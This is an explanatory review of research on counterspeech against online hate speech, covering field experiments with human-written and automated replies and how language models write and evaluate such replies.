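# Do AI-written replies to online hate speech change behaviour, and how can we tell?

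## What is counterspeech, and what would count as success?

Counterspeech is a direct reply to a hateful post that rebuts it or asks its author to reconsider. Volunteers and charities have written such replies on social media for years, some alone and some in groups with thousands of members, and researchers now use large language models to write them too. The replies work if they change what people do after reading them, but research on AI-written replies has mostly measured other things. *Beyond automation* (Cosola, Paciello and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and found that only a few tested counterspeech in real online settings. Many of the others used software or human raters to score the wording of the reply.

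In an invented example, someone posts on a town's Facebook page: "The immigrant families on Mill Road live off our taxes. Send the whole lot back." One reader might appeal to empathy: "Imagine your own kids reading that the week they moved somewhere new." Another might warn of consequences: "Your boss can see this page, and posts like this get accounts suspended." A third might offer a factual rebuttal: "Most of the adults on that road have jobs and pay the same taxes you do. The council publishes the numbers."

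The warning is a generic reply. It would fit under almost any hateful post, so a campaign could write it once and reuse it. The rebuttal makes sense only under this post, or one very like it. Researchers call such a reply contextualised, and they now mostly have language models write this kind. Schirch, Radivojevic and Buerger (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Response Strategies to Toxic Online Content*, count 25 approaches, including humour, ridicule and questions meant to make the post's author think. They also criticise papers on "empathy" for often leaving unclear whether it is for the people under attack or the person attacking them. Two studies of "counterspeech" may therefore have tested quite different things.

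The Future of Free Speech's *A toolkit on using counterspeech to tackle online hate speech* takes its material from the Dangerous Speech Project, a research group that distinguishes counterspeech (a direct response) from counternarrative (a broader alternative story about the world). Computer scientists tend to use the two words interchangeably, and their "counter-narrative" systems usually produce direct replies.

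### Hate speech, toxicity and the score between 0 and 1

No definition of hate speech is universally accepted. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* defines it as communication that attacks people, or uses discriminatory language about them, because of their religion, ethnicity, nationality, gender or another part of their identity. The Mill Road post is hate speech under this definition because it attacks families for being immigrants. "You're an idiot and nobody asked you" is toxic but doesn't meet the definition.

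Toxicity is the broader idea. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that will probably drive someone out of the discussion. Jigsaw is a Google subsidiary whose free scoring tool, Perspective API, became the standard instrument in this field. A researcher sends it a short text and gets back a score from 0 to 1.

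*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) explains that this number is the software's confidence that a text is toxic, assuming that half of all texts are. It does not measure how severe a comment is or how many people would object to it. A comment at 0.8 is therefore not twice as bad as one at 0.4, and anyone who wants to count "toxic posts" has to choose a cut-off. The tool also scores each text without its context. It tends to miss hatred in polite or coded language, and it has marked counterspeech as hateful, which is a problem for a study that scores a whole thread, including the replies.

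Jigsaw also retrained the model over the years without announcing every change, so the same text could get a different score later. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service. After that, nobody will be able to rerun the scoring behind the older studies.

### Why reply, and why give the job to a model

Deleting posts and banning accounts raise objections about free expression, and automatic detection makes mistakes. Counterspeech leaves the original post up, and anyone can reply without a decision from the platform or the police. In 1927 the US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis wrote that, where there is time for discussion, the remedy for harmful speech is more speech. Executives of social media companies have since made similar remarks. *Counterspeech*, Buerger's (2024) literature review for the Dangerous Speech Project, points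 out that neither Brandeis nor the executives offered any evidence that counterspeech works.

The case for using language models starts from a shortage of people to write counterspeech. In *Counterspeakers' Perspectives*, Mun, Buerger and colleagues (2024) surveyed 342 social media users, nearly all of them American. About 22% came across hate speech frequently or all the time, and 8% responded to it that often. The team also interviewed ten experienced counterspeakers. Across both groups, the obstacles were limited time and resources, lack of training, fear of personal harm, and doubt about whether replying did any good. In *Automatically Generating Counter-Speech*, Rogers describes counterspeakers who felt overwhelmed by the material they had to read, and some who became targets of hate themselves.

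Software can produce any number of replies and spare volunteers some of that exposure, but it doesn't resolve the doubt about impact. It also adds a new worry, which Mun and colleagues heard repeatedly, about whether a reply that no person wrote is authentic.

### Three audiences

At least three kinds of people may read a reply to the Mill Road post: the sender, who wrote the post; bystanders, who scroll past the exchange and belong to neither side; and the targets, here the immigrant families.

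*Why They Do It*, a paper that draws on more than 50 interviews, reports that counterspeakers almost universally want to reach bystanders rather than the people spreading the harmful speech. The Dangerous Speech Project's *Goals of Counterspeech* explains that bystanders usually outnumber senders, and that counterspeakers expect them to hold more moderate views and so be easier to persuade. Some counterspeakers hope to sway bystanders with no firm opinion, while others want to embolden those who already agree with them but have kept quiet. Yet Cosola and colleagues found that in almost all the studies they reviewed, researchers assumed the reply was meant for the sender. A reply could therefore fail by the researchers' standard but achieve what the counterspeaker wanted, or the reverse.

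Each audience has its own signs of success. Researchers can read some of them off the platform. For the rest they have to ask.

| Audience | What researchers can observe | What they have to ask about |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Deleting or editing the post; number of later hateful posts; toxicity scores of later posts; returning to the thread to argue | Attitude towards the group; belief in the claim |
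| Bystander | Likes and shares of the hateful post; likes for the reply; tone of their own comments | Attitude towards the group; willingness to speak up |
| Target | Staying in the discussion or leaving it; answering with hostility or without | Feeling safe; feeling that others are on their side |

Likes, views and reply counts are the easiest of these to collect and the hardest to interpret. Schirch and colleagues note that a post can attract a large audience because it makes people laugh or angry, and that the size of the audience does not show that anyone's beliefs or behaviour changed. Twenty new comments under the Mill Road post might be neighbours defending the families or people insulting each other.

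Even two measures of the same person's behaviour can give opposite results. Suppose the sender normally writes ten posts a week, four hateful ones that each score 0.8 for toxicity and six harmless ones that each score 0.1, for an average of 0.38. After the warning about his boss, he writes only three posts, two of them hateful. His hateful posts have halved, but his average toxicity has risen to 0.57 because he cut his harmless posts more sharply, from six to one. One research team could report a success from the count and another a failure from the average, and both calculations would be correct. If he stopped posting altogether, the count would fall to zero and there would be no average to calculate.

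A reply could also succeed with one audience and fail with another. The warning might frighten the sender into deleting his post but give an undecided neighbour no reason to think the post was wrong. A patient rebuttal might persuade the neighbour but provoke the sender into writing five more posts, which the families would then have to read.

### Belief, intention and behaviour

A reply can change what someone believes, what they say they will do, or what they actually do, without changing the others. A sender who fears for his job may stop posting but keep the same opinion of immigrants. The Dangerous Speech Project notes that some counterspeakers try to shame or annoy people, on the theory that this may change their conduct even if it does not change their minds. A person might also come to doubt a prejudice but keep sharing the same jokes with the same friends out of habit.

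Psychologists call the distance between plans and actions the intention-behaviour gap. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* (Conner and Norman, 2022), a research review, reports that intentions account for roughly a fifth of the variation between people in what they do. The link is weaker still in experiments, where interventions that produce a medium-to-large change in intentions typically produce a small-to-medium change in behaviour. People's intentions and sense of control together explained 31% of the variation in self-reported behaviour, but only 20% when researchers measured behaviour objectively. *Beyond the cross‐section* (Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis in which 46% of people who intended to exercise did not.

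Most of that evidence concerns health habits such as exercise, which are very different from arguing on Facebook. *The aversive bystander effect whereby egalitarian bystanders overestimate the confrontation of prejudice* reports a more closely related experiment. Some participants watched a player use a slur during a game and then had the chance to send him a message. Of these 38 people, 11 (29%) confronted him, 17 left the message box empty and 10 wrote something that did not challenge him. Other participants read a description of the same incident and rated how likely they would have been to confront him on a scale from 0 to 100, giving an average of 58. The comparison is rough, since the sample is small and a rating on a slider is not quite a probability. Still, the difference is large enough to justify caution whenever a study's main finding is that people say they would speak up.

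### How to read an experiment

Suppose researchers find 1,000 accounts that have just posted something hateful. They choose 500 at random to reply to and leave the other 500 alone. This random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything except the reply, including things nobody thought to measure, so a clear difference later points to the reply as the cause. The 500 accounts that get no reply are the control group, though in some studies the control group gets a different message instead. A study like this is called a field experiment when the participants are real users in their ordinary surroundings.

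Researchers need a control group of senders who get no reply to tell whether replying changes behaviour. They find senders when they post something hateful, which for many is an unusually bad day, and some would calm down within a week if nobody answered. In a simple before-and-after comparison, that improvement would look like an effect of the reply. Researchers also need the control group to detect a backfire, meaning that the reply left things worse than silence would have. If hateful posts fall by 5% among people who got a reply and by 15% among those who did not, the reply did harm.

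Because studies use different outcomes, researchers often express effects in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. If it is 0.20 for toxicity, a drop of 0.02 is an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 means that about 58% of the people who got the reply scored better than the control group's average, compared with 50% if the reply had no effect.

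Chance alone produces some difference between any two groups. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the reply did nothing. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. A result below this threshold does not mean there is a 95% chance that the reply works. A p-value above 0.05 does not show that the reply is useless either, since a small study can easily miss a small effect.

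The 0.05 rule also weakens quickly as the number of outcomes grows. A reply with no effect has a 5% chance of passing on any single outcome. Across ten unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one comes out "significant" is about 40%, and across twenty it is 64%. The table above has more than ten entries, and a team could create many more by trying different cut-offs for toxicity or different numbers of weeks. *Measuring transparency in the social sciences* describes the resulting error, in which a researcher runs many tests, notices a relationship and then "tests" it on the same data that suggested it.

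Preregistration is the usual protection. Researchers write down their design and analysis before they begin, post the plan publicly before they see any outcomes, and afterwards report every analysis they planned. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* treats these steps as the key features of preregistration. Researchers can also report other findings if they label them exploratory, but those findings need to be tested in a new experiment before anyone relies on them.

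## What have replies written by people achieved in field experiments?

Researchers have tested human-written replies on real users since 2015, and their results are the baseline for judging AI-written ones. A model's tailoring is useful only if its replies work better than one sentence pasted under hundreds of hateful posts.

Most of these studies are randomised field experiments in which the reply comes from an account that looks like an ordinary user's, and researchers track the people who posted the hate speech for between a week and two months. The replies are short and nearly all generic, with at most the name of the attacked group changed. There are far larger collections of spontaneous replies, such as the 130,000 German Twitter discussions in *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions*, but nobody assigned those replies at random.

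### Who sends the reply

Munger (2016), in *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, searched Twitter in August and September 2015 for white men who had directed an anti-black slur at another user. He checked each profile by hand, removed apparent minors and men who seemed to be joking with friends, and kept only habitual offenders, who used an offensive term in at least 3% of their tweets. Of the remaining 242 men, 51 formed a control group that received no message. The rest all received the same reminder that "there are real people who are hurt when you harass them".

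Munger varied the account that sent the reply. He gave each account a cartoon portrait with the same face and smart clothes, but with white or black skin and a name to match. Some accounts had at most ten followers, while others had 500 to 550, which he had bought. Between 44 and 50 men received a reply from each of the four kinds of account.

Only the white account with many followers made a clear difference. In the first week, the men who heard from it reduced their daily use of the slur by 0.26 more than the control group did. The difference shrank to 0.16 over two weeks and 0.11 over a month, and after two months Munger could no longer distinguish it from zero. He estimates that the 50 men used the slur 186 fewer times in the month after the message, an average of just under four fewer per man.

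The message may also have backfired on some men. The reduction appeared only among the 158 anonymous men, although Munger had expected the message to work best on those who used their real name or their own photograph, because he thought they had more invested in their online communities. Among the 84 identifiable men, those who heard from the black account with few followers used the slur 0.28 more times a day in the first week. The 84 men were spread over five groups, so that comparison involves fewer than twenty people on each side and could easily be a fluke.

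Authority also mattered on Arabic-language Twitter, where Siegel and Badaan (2020), in *#No2Sectarianism*, replied to sectarian hate speech. The most consistently effective messages appealed to a shared religious identity and carried an endorsement from elite figures. To compare AI-written and human-written replies fairly, researchers therefore have to post both from the same kind of account. Otherwise, they could mistake the effect of a different account for the effect of a different text.

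### Getting the post deleted

The wording of a reply also matters. Munger (2021), in *Don't @ Me*, replied to people in uncivil political arguments before the 2016 US election and found that replies with moral appeals reduced incivility more than replies without them. Like this study, the larger experiments on hate speech kept the accounts similar and varied the text.

Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues (2021), in *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech*, ran theirs on Twitter between November 2020 and January 2021, with 1,350 people who had posted racist or xenophobic tweets. Six accounts run by people, with nothing in their profiles to suggest gender, ethnicity or nationality, sent the replies within 24 hours. The experiment compared three kinds of reply with silence:

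- Empathy: "For African Americans, it really hurts to see people use language like this."
- Warning: a reminder that the sender's friends and family could see the tweet too.
- Humour: a picture of an animal with a caption such as "It's time to stop tweeting".

In this sample, 74 senders deleted their tweets unprompted, before the replies went out. The empathy message raised the chance of deletion by 8.4 percentage points over the control group, an effect of 0.21 standard deviations (p = 0.009). However, correcting for the six outcomes measured raised the p-value to 0.053. Humour and warnings had no significant effect on any of the six.

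Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*, followed this up a year later with many of the same researchers. The final sample was 2,102 xenophobic tweets, each from a different sender, mostly in the United States. The researchers tested three versions of an empathy message. One asked the sender to imagine reading the tweet as a member of the group it attacked. Another drew an analogy with the sender's own experience: "Think about the last time someone attacked you on Twitter." The third described the hurt felt by a friend or colleague from the group, and was the most similar to the successful message from 2021. A separate set of senders received a plain message of disapproval, which acknowledged their anger but told them not to use such language.

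| | No reply | Disapproval | Any perspective message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders in the group | 632 | 377 | 1,093 |
| Deleted the tweet | 5.1% | 6.6% | 8.7% |
| Average likes for the tweet | 1.98 | 1.50 | 0.91 |
| Average retweets | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Xenophobic share of tweets over the next four weeks | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Perspective messages raised the share of people who deleted their tweet from 5.1% to 8.7%, which is the firmest result in any of these experiments. The effect is statistically significant (p = 0.003, or p = 0.012 after correction for multiple outcomes) but small, at 0.14 standard deviations. The team had to send about 28 replies for each additional deletion.

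It is much less clear that the appeal to perspective caused the extra deletions. Users who received a message of disapproval also deleted more tweets than those who received no reply, though not significantly more, and none of the three perspective messages led to significantly more deletions than disapproval did. The analogy came closest (p = 0.10). The researchers had predicted that the story about a friend or colleague would do best, but it didn't. On its own, it raised deletions by 0.12 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 for the similar message in 2021, and the result was no longer significant after correction (p = 0.20). The second experiment therefore supports the claim that replying gets a few more tweets deleted, but it is only weak evidence for any particular theory of what to write.

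A deletion also doesn't show whether the messages changed private attitudes or only made people less willing to express hostility in public, a question Gennaro and colleagues leave open.

### What senders post afterwards

Volunteers who reply to hateful posts presumably hope to do more than get one tweet removed, but there is less evidence on whether replies change later behaviour.

Hangartner and colleagues followed their senders for four weeks. Those who got the empathy message posted 1.3 fewer xenophobic tweets than the control group, with a p-value of 0.056, or 0.112 after correction. The team had not preregistered this count as an outcome and labels it exploratory. Immigration Policy Lab's *Empathy Helps Counter Hate Speech*, the research group's summary for the public, presents the same finding with much more certainty than the paper, as a "key stat" of around one-third fewer racist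 or xenophobic comments.

The same people also posted 91.6 fewer tweets in total, or about 70 fewer for each xenophobic tweet avoided. The preregistered outcome was the xenophobic share of all tweets, and the empathy message had no significant effect on it. If these estimates are right, the reply made people tweet less overall without noticeably reducing the share of their tweets that was hateful. Hangartner and colleagues recommend that future studies look for "chilling" effects on ordinary speech.

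Gennaro and colleagues checked for that silencing effect in the later experiment and found little sign of it, but they found no clear drop in hateful posting either. The xenophobic share of later tweets was 0.3% after a perspective message and 0.6% after no message, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.178). Xenophobic tweets were rare in every group, so a few prolific senders could produce a difference of this size by chance.

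The experiment may have been too small. The estimated effect was 0.084 standard deviations, and a study would need roughly 2,200 people in each group to detect an effect that small reliably. Gennaro and colleagues had 632 in their control group. Their measure was also narrow, since a tweet counted as xenophobic only if it contained a word from the team's list and Perspective API put the probability of severe toxicity at 50% or more. If someone switched from slurs to politer insinuations, the measure would have shown a drop in xenophobic tweets.

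The main analysis also leaves out 253 of the original senders, whom Twitter suspended before the four weeks were up, and 86 others whose accounts had closed, gone private or become unreadable. Losses were broadly similar across the groups, so they probably don't distort the comparison. But the results only describe senders who stayed within Twitter's rules, or at least escaped punishment, and some of the worst offenders are missing.

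Munger's 2015 experiment remains the best evidence that a single reply can change later conduct. His design made a change easier to detect, because he chose people who used the slur often, so there was more behaviour to reduce, and he counted one unmistakable word instead of relying on a classifier. Even so, only one of his four accounts had an effect, on a group of 50 men, and that effect had faded by the second month.

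### Likes and angry answers

Gennaro and colleagues also found that the hateful tweet got 1.98 likes on average when nobody replied and 0.91 after a perspective message (p = 0.040, or 0.080 after correction). Retweets fell too, but not significantly.

The deletions caused part of the fall in likes, because the team counted a deleted tweet as having zero likes. A reply that persuades a sender to delete therefore lowers the average even if no bystander behaves differently. A rough calculation suggests that this explains only a little of the difference. If the additional deleted tweets had been typical, the average would have fallen from 1.98 to about 1.90. For deletion to explain the whole drop to 0.91, those tweets would have needed about 30 likes each, some fifteen times the average. That is possible, since a few popular tweets can dominate an average this low, but the researchers got similar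 results when they transformed the numbers to reduce the influence of outliers. Some bystanders probably held back their likes, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on deletion.

Few of the senders who wrote back apologised. Two members of the team read all 418 answers and classed 13 as apologetic, 225 as neutral and 180 as hostile, meaning that the sender doubled down on the xenophobic message or attacked the account that had replied. Around 30% of Munger's subjects also answered him, some with the same slur he had asked them to stop using.

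These hostile answers don't show that the replies backfired, because deletions went up in the same experiment and the control group had no reply to be angry about. But a counterspeaker who judged her work by her notifications would think it was failing, and the targets of the hate speech can read the hostile answers too.

### Prewritten replies posted by software

In the Twitter experiments, people picked out the hateful posts by hand. In two studies on Reddit, a site divided into thousands of topic forums called subreddits, software found the posts and sent replies worded by people. These studies come closest to what an AI system would do at scale.

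*Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots* (Hemphill, Burton and colleagues, 2026) used data from November 2019 to April 2020. The researchers' software scanned new Reddit comments for personal insults, which included hate speech but also remarks like "You are pathetic". It found 26,298 people who had posted one in a suitable subreddit, and the researchers assigned 2,955 of them to get a reply. A bot then picked one of 35 prewritten messages at random. Some were soothing ("Hey man, do you need a hug?"), while others were scoldings, apologies on another person's behalf, or memes.

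Hemphill and colleagues found that people who got an automated reply to an insult were as likely as the control group to post another insult in the following week. They posted no fewer insults overall, and insults did not make up a smaller percentage of their comments. These results don't support, as a general statement, the abstract's claim that "automated replies to insults can effectively reduce their rate".

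The favourable reading rests on the model of how many insults people posted. It has two relevant parts. Getting a reply multiplies a person's expected number of insults by 1.064, which is an increase. The model then multiplies by 0.987 for every percentage point of insults among that person's comments in the previous month. If insults made up x% of those earlier comments, the combined effect of a reply is:

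1.064 × 0.987^x

A value above 1 means more insults than without a reply. The value is 1.05 (5% more) for someone whose earlier comments were 1% insults, and 0.93 (7% fewer) for someone at 10%. The break-even point is ln(1.064) ÷ −ln(0.987), or about 4.7%. The model therefore implies fewer insults only for people above that level, and slightly more for everyone else.

The raw averages also show little sign that the replies reduced insults. The control group posted 1.14 insults per person in the following week, while the groups that got the seven types of reply averaged between 1.17 and 1.28. These differences are small and don't account for people's earlier behaviour.

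The benefit is doubtful even among frequent insulters. After a reply, they posted fewer insults, but in the separate model of percentages, insults made up a slightly larger share of their comments. Hemphill and colleagues suggest that these people may have become less active without becoming less anti-social.

The abstract also names appreciation as the best strategy, meaning replies that thanked people for their views and asked for civility. The same arithmetic applies here, with a stronger effect. For appreciation, the count model multiplies the expected number of insults by 1.318, and by a further 0.949 for each percentage point, so it implies fewer insults only above about 5.3%. For someone at 1%, it implies 25% more. With seven strategies and three outcomes, there were also many chances for one strategy to look good by luck, and the researchers say they were not aiming to test individual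 strategies formally.

*Artificial intelligence against hate* (Bilewicz, Tempska and colleagues, 2021) reports a more encouraging result from a weaker design. Its bot assembled replies from sentence fragments that the team had programmed in advance, rather than generating them with a large language model. It posted from a purchased account with an established history and waited a few minutes before each reply to seem human. For about six months, it answered personal attacks in the subreddits r/MensRights and r/TooAfraidToAsk with disapproval, a general statement about respect, or an appeal to empathy.

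Among people who received a disapproving reply, personal attacks fell from 2.3% of comments in the 60 days before the reply to 1.7% in the 60 days after. The falls were similar for the other two messages, from 2.1% to 1.4% and from 2.5% to 2.0%. In a comparison group that got no reply, the share changed little, from 1.9% to 2.0%.

But the 437 people in that comparison group came from other subreddits rather than being randomly assigned, and they started out less aggressive than the 454 who got replies. The "after" period also began just after an attack for people who got a reply, but at a random moment for the comparison group. Some of the improvement could therefore be people calming down on their own. The team also kept only users who commented at least as often afterwards as before, so the data exclude anyone who stopped commenting because of the bot. Bilewicz and colleagues acknowledge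 the lack of full randomisation and call for a proper trial. Four of the seven authors worked for Samurai Labs, the company whose software detected the attacks.

Hemphill and colleagues used random assignment, included several times as many people as the other study, and found no overall benefit. Their study differs in other ways, including a much shorter follow-up and a rule that kept the bot out of men's rights forums, where a pilot had suggested it would be unwelcome. Still, if the two studies' results conflict on whether automated replies reduce insults in general, the randomised study deserves more weight.

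### The standard that AI-written replies have to meet

A good human-written reply gets a few more hateful posts deleted, with a best estimate of 3.6 extra posts in every hundred. An earlier estimate of 8.4 comes from a smaller sample. Effects on what senders post in the following weeks are smaller, less certain or short-lived, and the largest test of automated replies found no overall effect. AI-written replies could do better by getting clearly more posts deleted, or by causing a lasting fall in hateful posts that isn't explained by people posting less overall.

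The standard may be low because the treatment is so small, usually one or two sentences sent once by a stranger. In *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, Jahani, Kolic and colleagues (2026) tested a much more intensive treatment. Over 20 weeks, they sent video messages from Nigerian celebrities to X users who had previously engaged with ethnic hate speech, in a trial with 73,136 people. Where the campaign reached a large share of a user's audience, reposts of that user's hateful posts fell, by more than half for the most exposed accounts. The messages were broadcasts, not replies, so this figure is not a target for counterspeech. It does suggest that repetition, fame and reaching the audience as well as the sender can have effects that a single reply has not had.

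The results for human-written replies are also getting old. Munger studied Twitter users in 2015, and Gennaro and colleagues finished collecting data in January 2022, before Elon Musk bought the company. A deletion rate of 8.7% under those conditions may not hold on X today. It is safest to compare generic and AI-written replies in the same experiment, on the same platform and in the same weeks, as *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech* (2024) did with 2,664 Twitter users.

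## How do models write counterspeech, and do quality scores predict its effects?

Systems for writing counterspeech work in up to four steps. Software detects a hateful post, a language model drafts a reply from the post, instructions and context, a search tool may supply facts, and a person may check the draft. Researchers usually evaluate replies offline, meaning they score the text without posting it. This is quick and cheap, and exposes nobody to a bad reply. But the scores are only useful if higher-scoring replies get better reactions from readers, and researchers have rarely checked whether they do.

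### From hateful post to finished reply

The detector is usually a classifier, a program that learns how to sort posts by studying examples labelled by people. In *Echoes of Discord*, Song, Perez and colleagues (2025) ran three classifiers over Reddit comments and counted a comment as hateful only when all three agreed. A live system needs similar caution because it could otherwise publicly rebuke someone who did nothing wrong, but this caution also makes it miss more real hate speech.

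The simplest prompt contains only the hateful post and a request for a counterspeech reply. Developers can also specify a strategy or a role. *Think Like a Person Before Responding* (Ngueajio, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2025) compared a plain request with instructions to write as a charity worker and as a compassionate charity worker. Prompts can also include context, such as earlier comments in the thread or a sample of the sender's other posts. If the man who posted about Mill Road had just been complaining about a council decision, the reply could address that.

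A model that writes a rebuttal from memory may invent a statistic, so some systems first look up documents, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Damo, Cabrio and Villata (2025), in *Beating Hateful Narratives on Social Media with Facts*, built a system on 32,792 documents from the United Nations and the European Union, split into about 3.2 million paragraphs. For each hateful post, the software finds the three most similar paragraphs, and a language model summarises them and writes a reply of at most two sentences. With retrieval, the replies were better grounded in fact and seemed more effective to evaluators. However, a similar paragraph doesn't always contain the relevant fact. For example, a UN resolution on migrants' rights might closely match the Mill Road post but contain nothing about who on that road has a job.

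Martone, Bonaldi and Guerini (2026), in *Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation*, measured how much work people still have to do after a model drafts a reply. They wrote 108 hateful messages around claims that fact-checkers had already examined, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote three replies to each. One reply followed fact-checkers' guidelines and used a fact-checking article, one followed charities' guidelines and used their reports on stereotypes, and one combined both approaches. Eleven fact-checkers and twelve charity workers then revised the 324 replies. About 40% were adequate without changes.

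The experts had different aims. Fact-checkers' guidelines call for unemotional language, while the charities' guidelines recommend empathy with the fears behind a hateful post. One message claimed that even Barack Obama had objected to letting people into the country without checks. The model's reply confirmed that he had expressed concerns about immigration, and ended with a sentence about recognising immigrants' contributions. The fact-checker added that Obama was a senator speaking in 2005, and deleted the ending because it broke the fact-checking guidelines, though a charity worker might well have kept it. After the experts' edits, crowdworkers rated the combined approach best overall.

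A newer model might need less editing than GPT-4o mini, which dates from 2024. But the team gave GPT-4o mini carefully selected documents, and spent about five person-months preparing these, the guidelines and the messages. A system that replies to whatever appears on a platform wouldn't have that help.

Models also tend to write too much. In one standard collection, replies written with charity workers averaged 25 words. When Ngueajio and colleagues gave three models the same hateful posts, the average was between 52 and 122 words, depending on the model and prompt. The models' replies typically required college-level reading skills, while the human ones were at about the level of a US eighth- or ninth-grader. The compassionate prompt produced the longest replies, but they were also the easiest to read. Developers can fix the length with an instruction, as Damo and colleagues did with their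 two-sentence limit. Without a limit, a rater who is paid to read a long reply in full may find it thorough even if someone scrolling on a phone would skip it.

### Overlap with a reference text

Many automatic scores compare a new reply with a reference reply that a person wrote to the same post. BLEU measures how many of the new reply's words and short phrases also occur in the reference. ROUGE was designed to measure how much of the reference reappears in the new reply, though researchers often use a version that also measures how much of the new reply appears in the reference. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words' meanings, so synonyms can raise the score.

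Suppose the reference reply to the Mill Road post is "Most of the adults on that road have jobs and pay taxes", which has 12 words. One simple version of ROUGE is:

2 × shared words ÷ (words in the new reply + words in the reference)

| New reply | Words | Shared with reference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Most of the adults on that road have no jobs and pay no taxes." | 14 | 12 | 24 ÷ 26 = 0.92 |
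| "Your neighbours there work and contribute like everybody else." | 9 | 1 | 2 ÷ 21 = 0.10 |

The reply that repeats the prejudice scores 0.92 because it differs from the reference only in two uses of the word "no". The sensible rebuttal scores 0.10 because it shares only the word "and" with the reference.

BERTScore would score the rebuttal more fairly, but it can fail to separate good replies from bad ones. Hong, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Outcome-Constrained Large Language Models for Countering Hate Speech*, tested many ways of generating replies. Every method had an average BERTScore between 0.80 and 0.86, although human raters thought some were much better than others. Refining the formula also can't solve the problem that a hateful post can have many good replies, and a reply may differ from the reference because it is better.

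### Human ratings

Human raters either score each reply, often from 1 to 5, or choose the better of two. Raters find it hard to tell neighbouring points on a scale apart. Choosing between two replies is easier, but the number of pairs of systems to compare grows quickly, from 45 for ten systems to 4,950 for a hundred.

The choice of raters also matters. Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Can NLP Tackle Hate Speech in the Real World?*, reviewed 74 computer science papers on counterspeech and found 26 in which the authors or other academics did the labelling or evaluation. Damo and colleagues found that members of the group under attack judged replies differently from other people. Retrieving facts narrowed this gap but did not close it.

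Some studies ask raters whether a reply would persuade the sender or calm the discussion. Raters can only guess how a stranger would react, and their guesses may be unreliable. The experiment on confronting a slur showed that people predict even their own behaviour badly.

### Language models as judges

Human ratings cost money and expose raters to a lot of hate speech, so researchers increasingly ask a language model to do the rating. In November 2026, Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, compared 12 models with human experts. The models rated 1,400 human-written replies that experts had already scored for four qualities:

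- relevance, or how well the reply addresses the hateful post
- coherence, or whether it makes specific arguments that fit together
- aggressiveness
- suitableness, or whether someone could use it without editing

Each model scored single replies and also chose between pairs, with three styles of prompt. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

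κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

κ measures how much two judges agree beyond chance, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If they agree on 70% of replies when chance alone would give 50%, κ is 0.4. The table gives the best result any model achieved with any prompt.

| Quality | Best κ with experts, single replies | Best κ with experts, two replies to the same post |
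|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Coherence | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Aggressiveness | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Suitableness | 0.03 | 0.04 |

These figures are low, especially since each is the best of 36 attempts. A system that replaced the human check would need to judge suitableness, and no model clearly beat random scoring on either of these tasks.

The models agreed with each other far more than with the experts. When choosing the more coherent of two replies, OLMo 2 32B and Llama 3.3 70B reached a κ of 0.76, compared with 0.21 between OLMo and the experts. A developer who used one of these models to check the other would see high agreement but learn little about what an expert would think.

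A model judge may still be good enough to compare two systems over hundreds of replies, even if it is unreliable for choosing which reply to post. Part of the disagreement arose because the models and experts used the scale differently. The experts were harsh, giving half of these human-written replies the lowest mark for suitableness. On aggressiveness, one model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.43 with the experts' scores, so it tended to agree with them about which replies were more aggressive. Alali and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a model ranked whole systems much as people did.

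All 12 models were open-weight, several generations old, and had to answer with only a score or label. Earlier research found that GPT-4 agreed with experts more than open-weight models did, so the newest commercial models may do better too. But closer agreement with experts would not show that the experts can tell which replies work.

### When automatic scores and people disagree

*Contextualized Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the same replies with both automatic scores and human ratings. The study first appeared in December 2024 and used Llama 2, an old model from Meta. The researchers tested 36 versions, varying the context in the prompt and the examples used for extra training. Each version answered the same 128 toxic comments from political forums on Reddit.

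The team calculated seven automatic indicators, including readability, toxicity and variety. Some were crude. The relevance indicator, for example, measured word overlap between the reply and the toxic comment, so quoting the insult back would raise the score. The team combined the indicators to rank the versions and picked six for human evaluation, including both high-ranked and low-ranked ones. They added a baseline that had received only the toxic comment. In one experiment, 2,444 crowdworkers saw only the comments and replies. In another, 2,353 also saw information about the forum, the conversation and the sender.

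Only some of the contextualised versions beat the baseline. When raters didn't see the context, they judged one version more adequate than the baseline and more likely to persuade the sender to return civilly. That version had received the previous comments and ten of the sender's earlier posts. When raters saw the context, the version they rated clearly more likely to persuade the sender was a different one, which had received the previous comments but not the sender's history. Four of the six selected versions, all with extra training on example replies or Reddit conversations, did worse than the baseline on almost everything, although some seemed more human. The study therefore supports giving a model the conversation, but it doesn't show that more tailoring is always better.

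The automatic ranking was no help in finding the good versions. Seven versions make 21 pairs, and the reported correlations (Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair) translate into the following counts:

| Rankings compared | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Raters without context and raters with context | 0.62 | 17 of 21 |
| Automatic indicators and raters without context | −0.05 | 10 of 21 |
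| Automatic indicators and raters with context | −0.43 | 6 of 21 |

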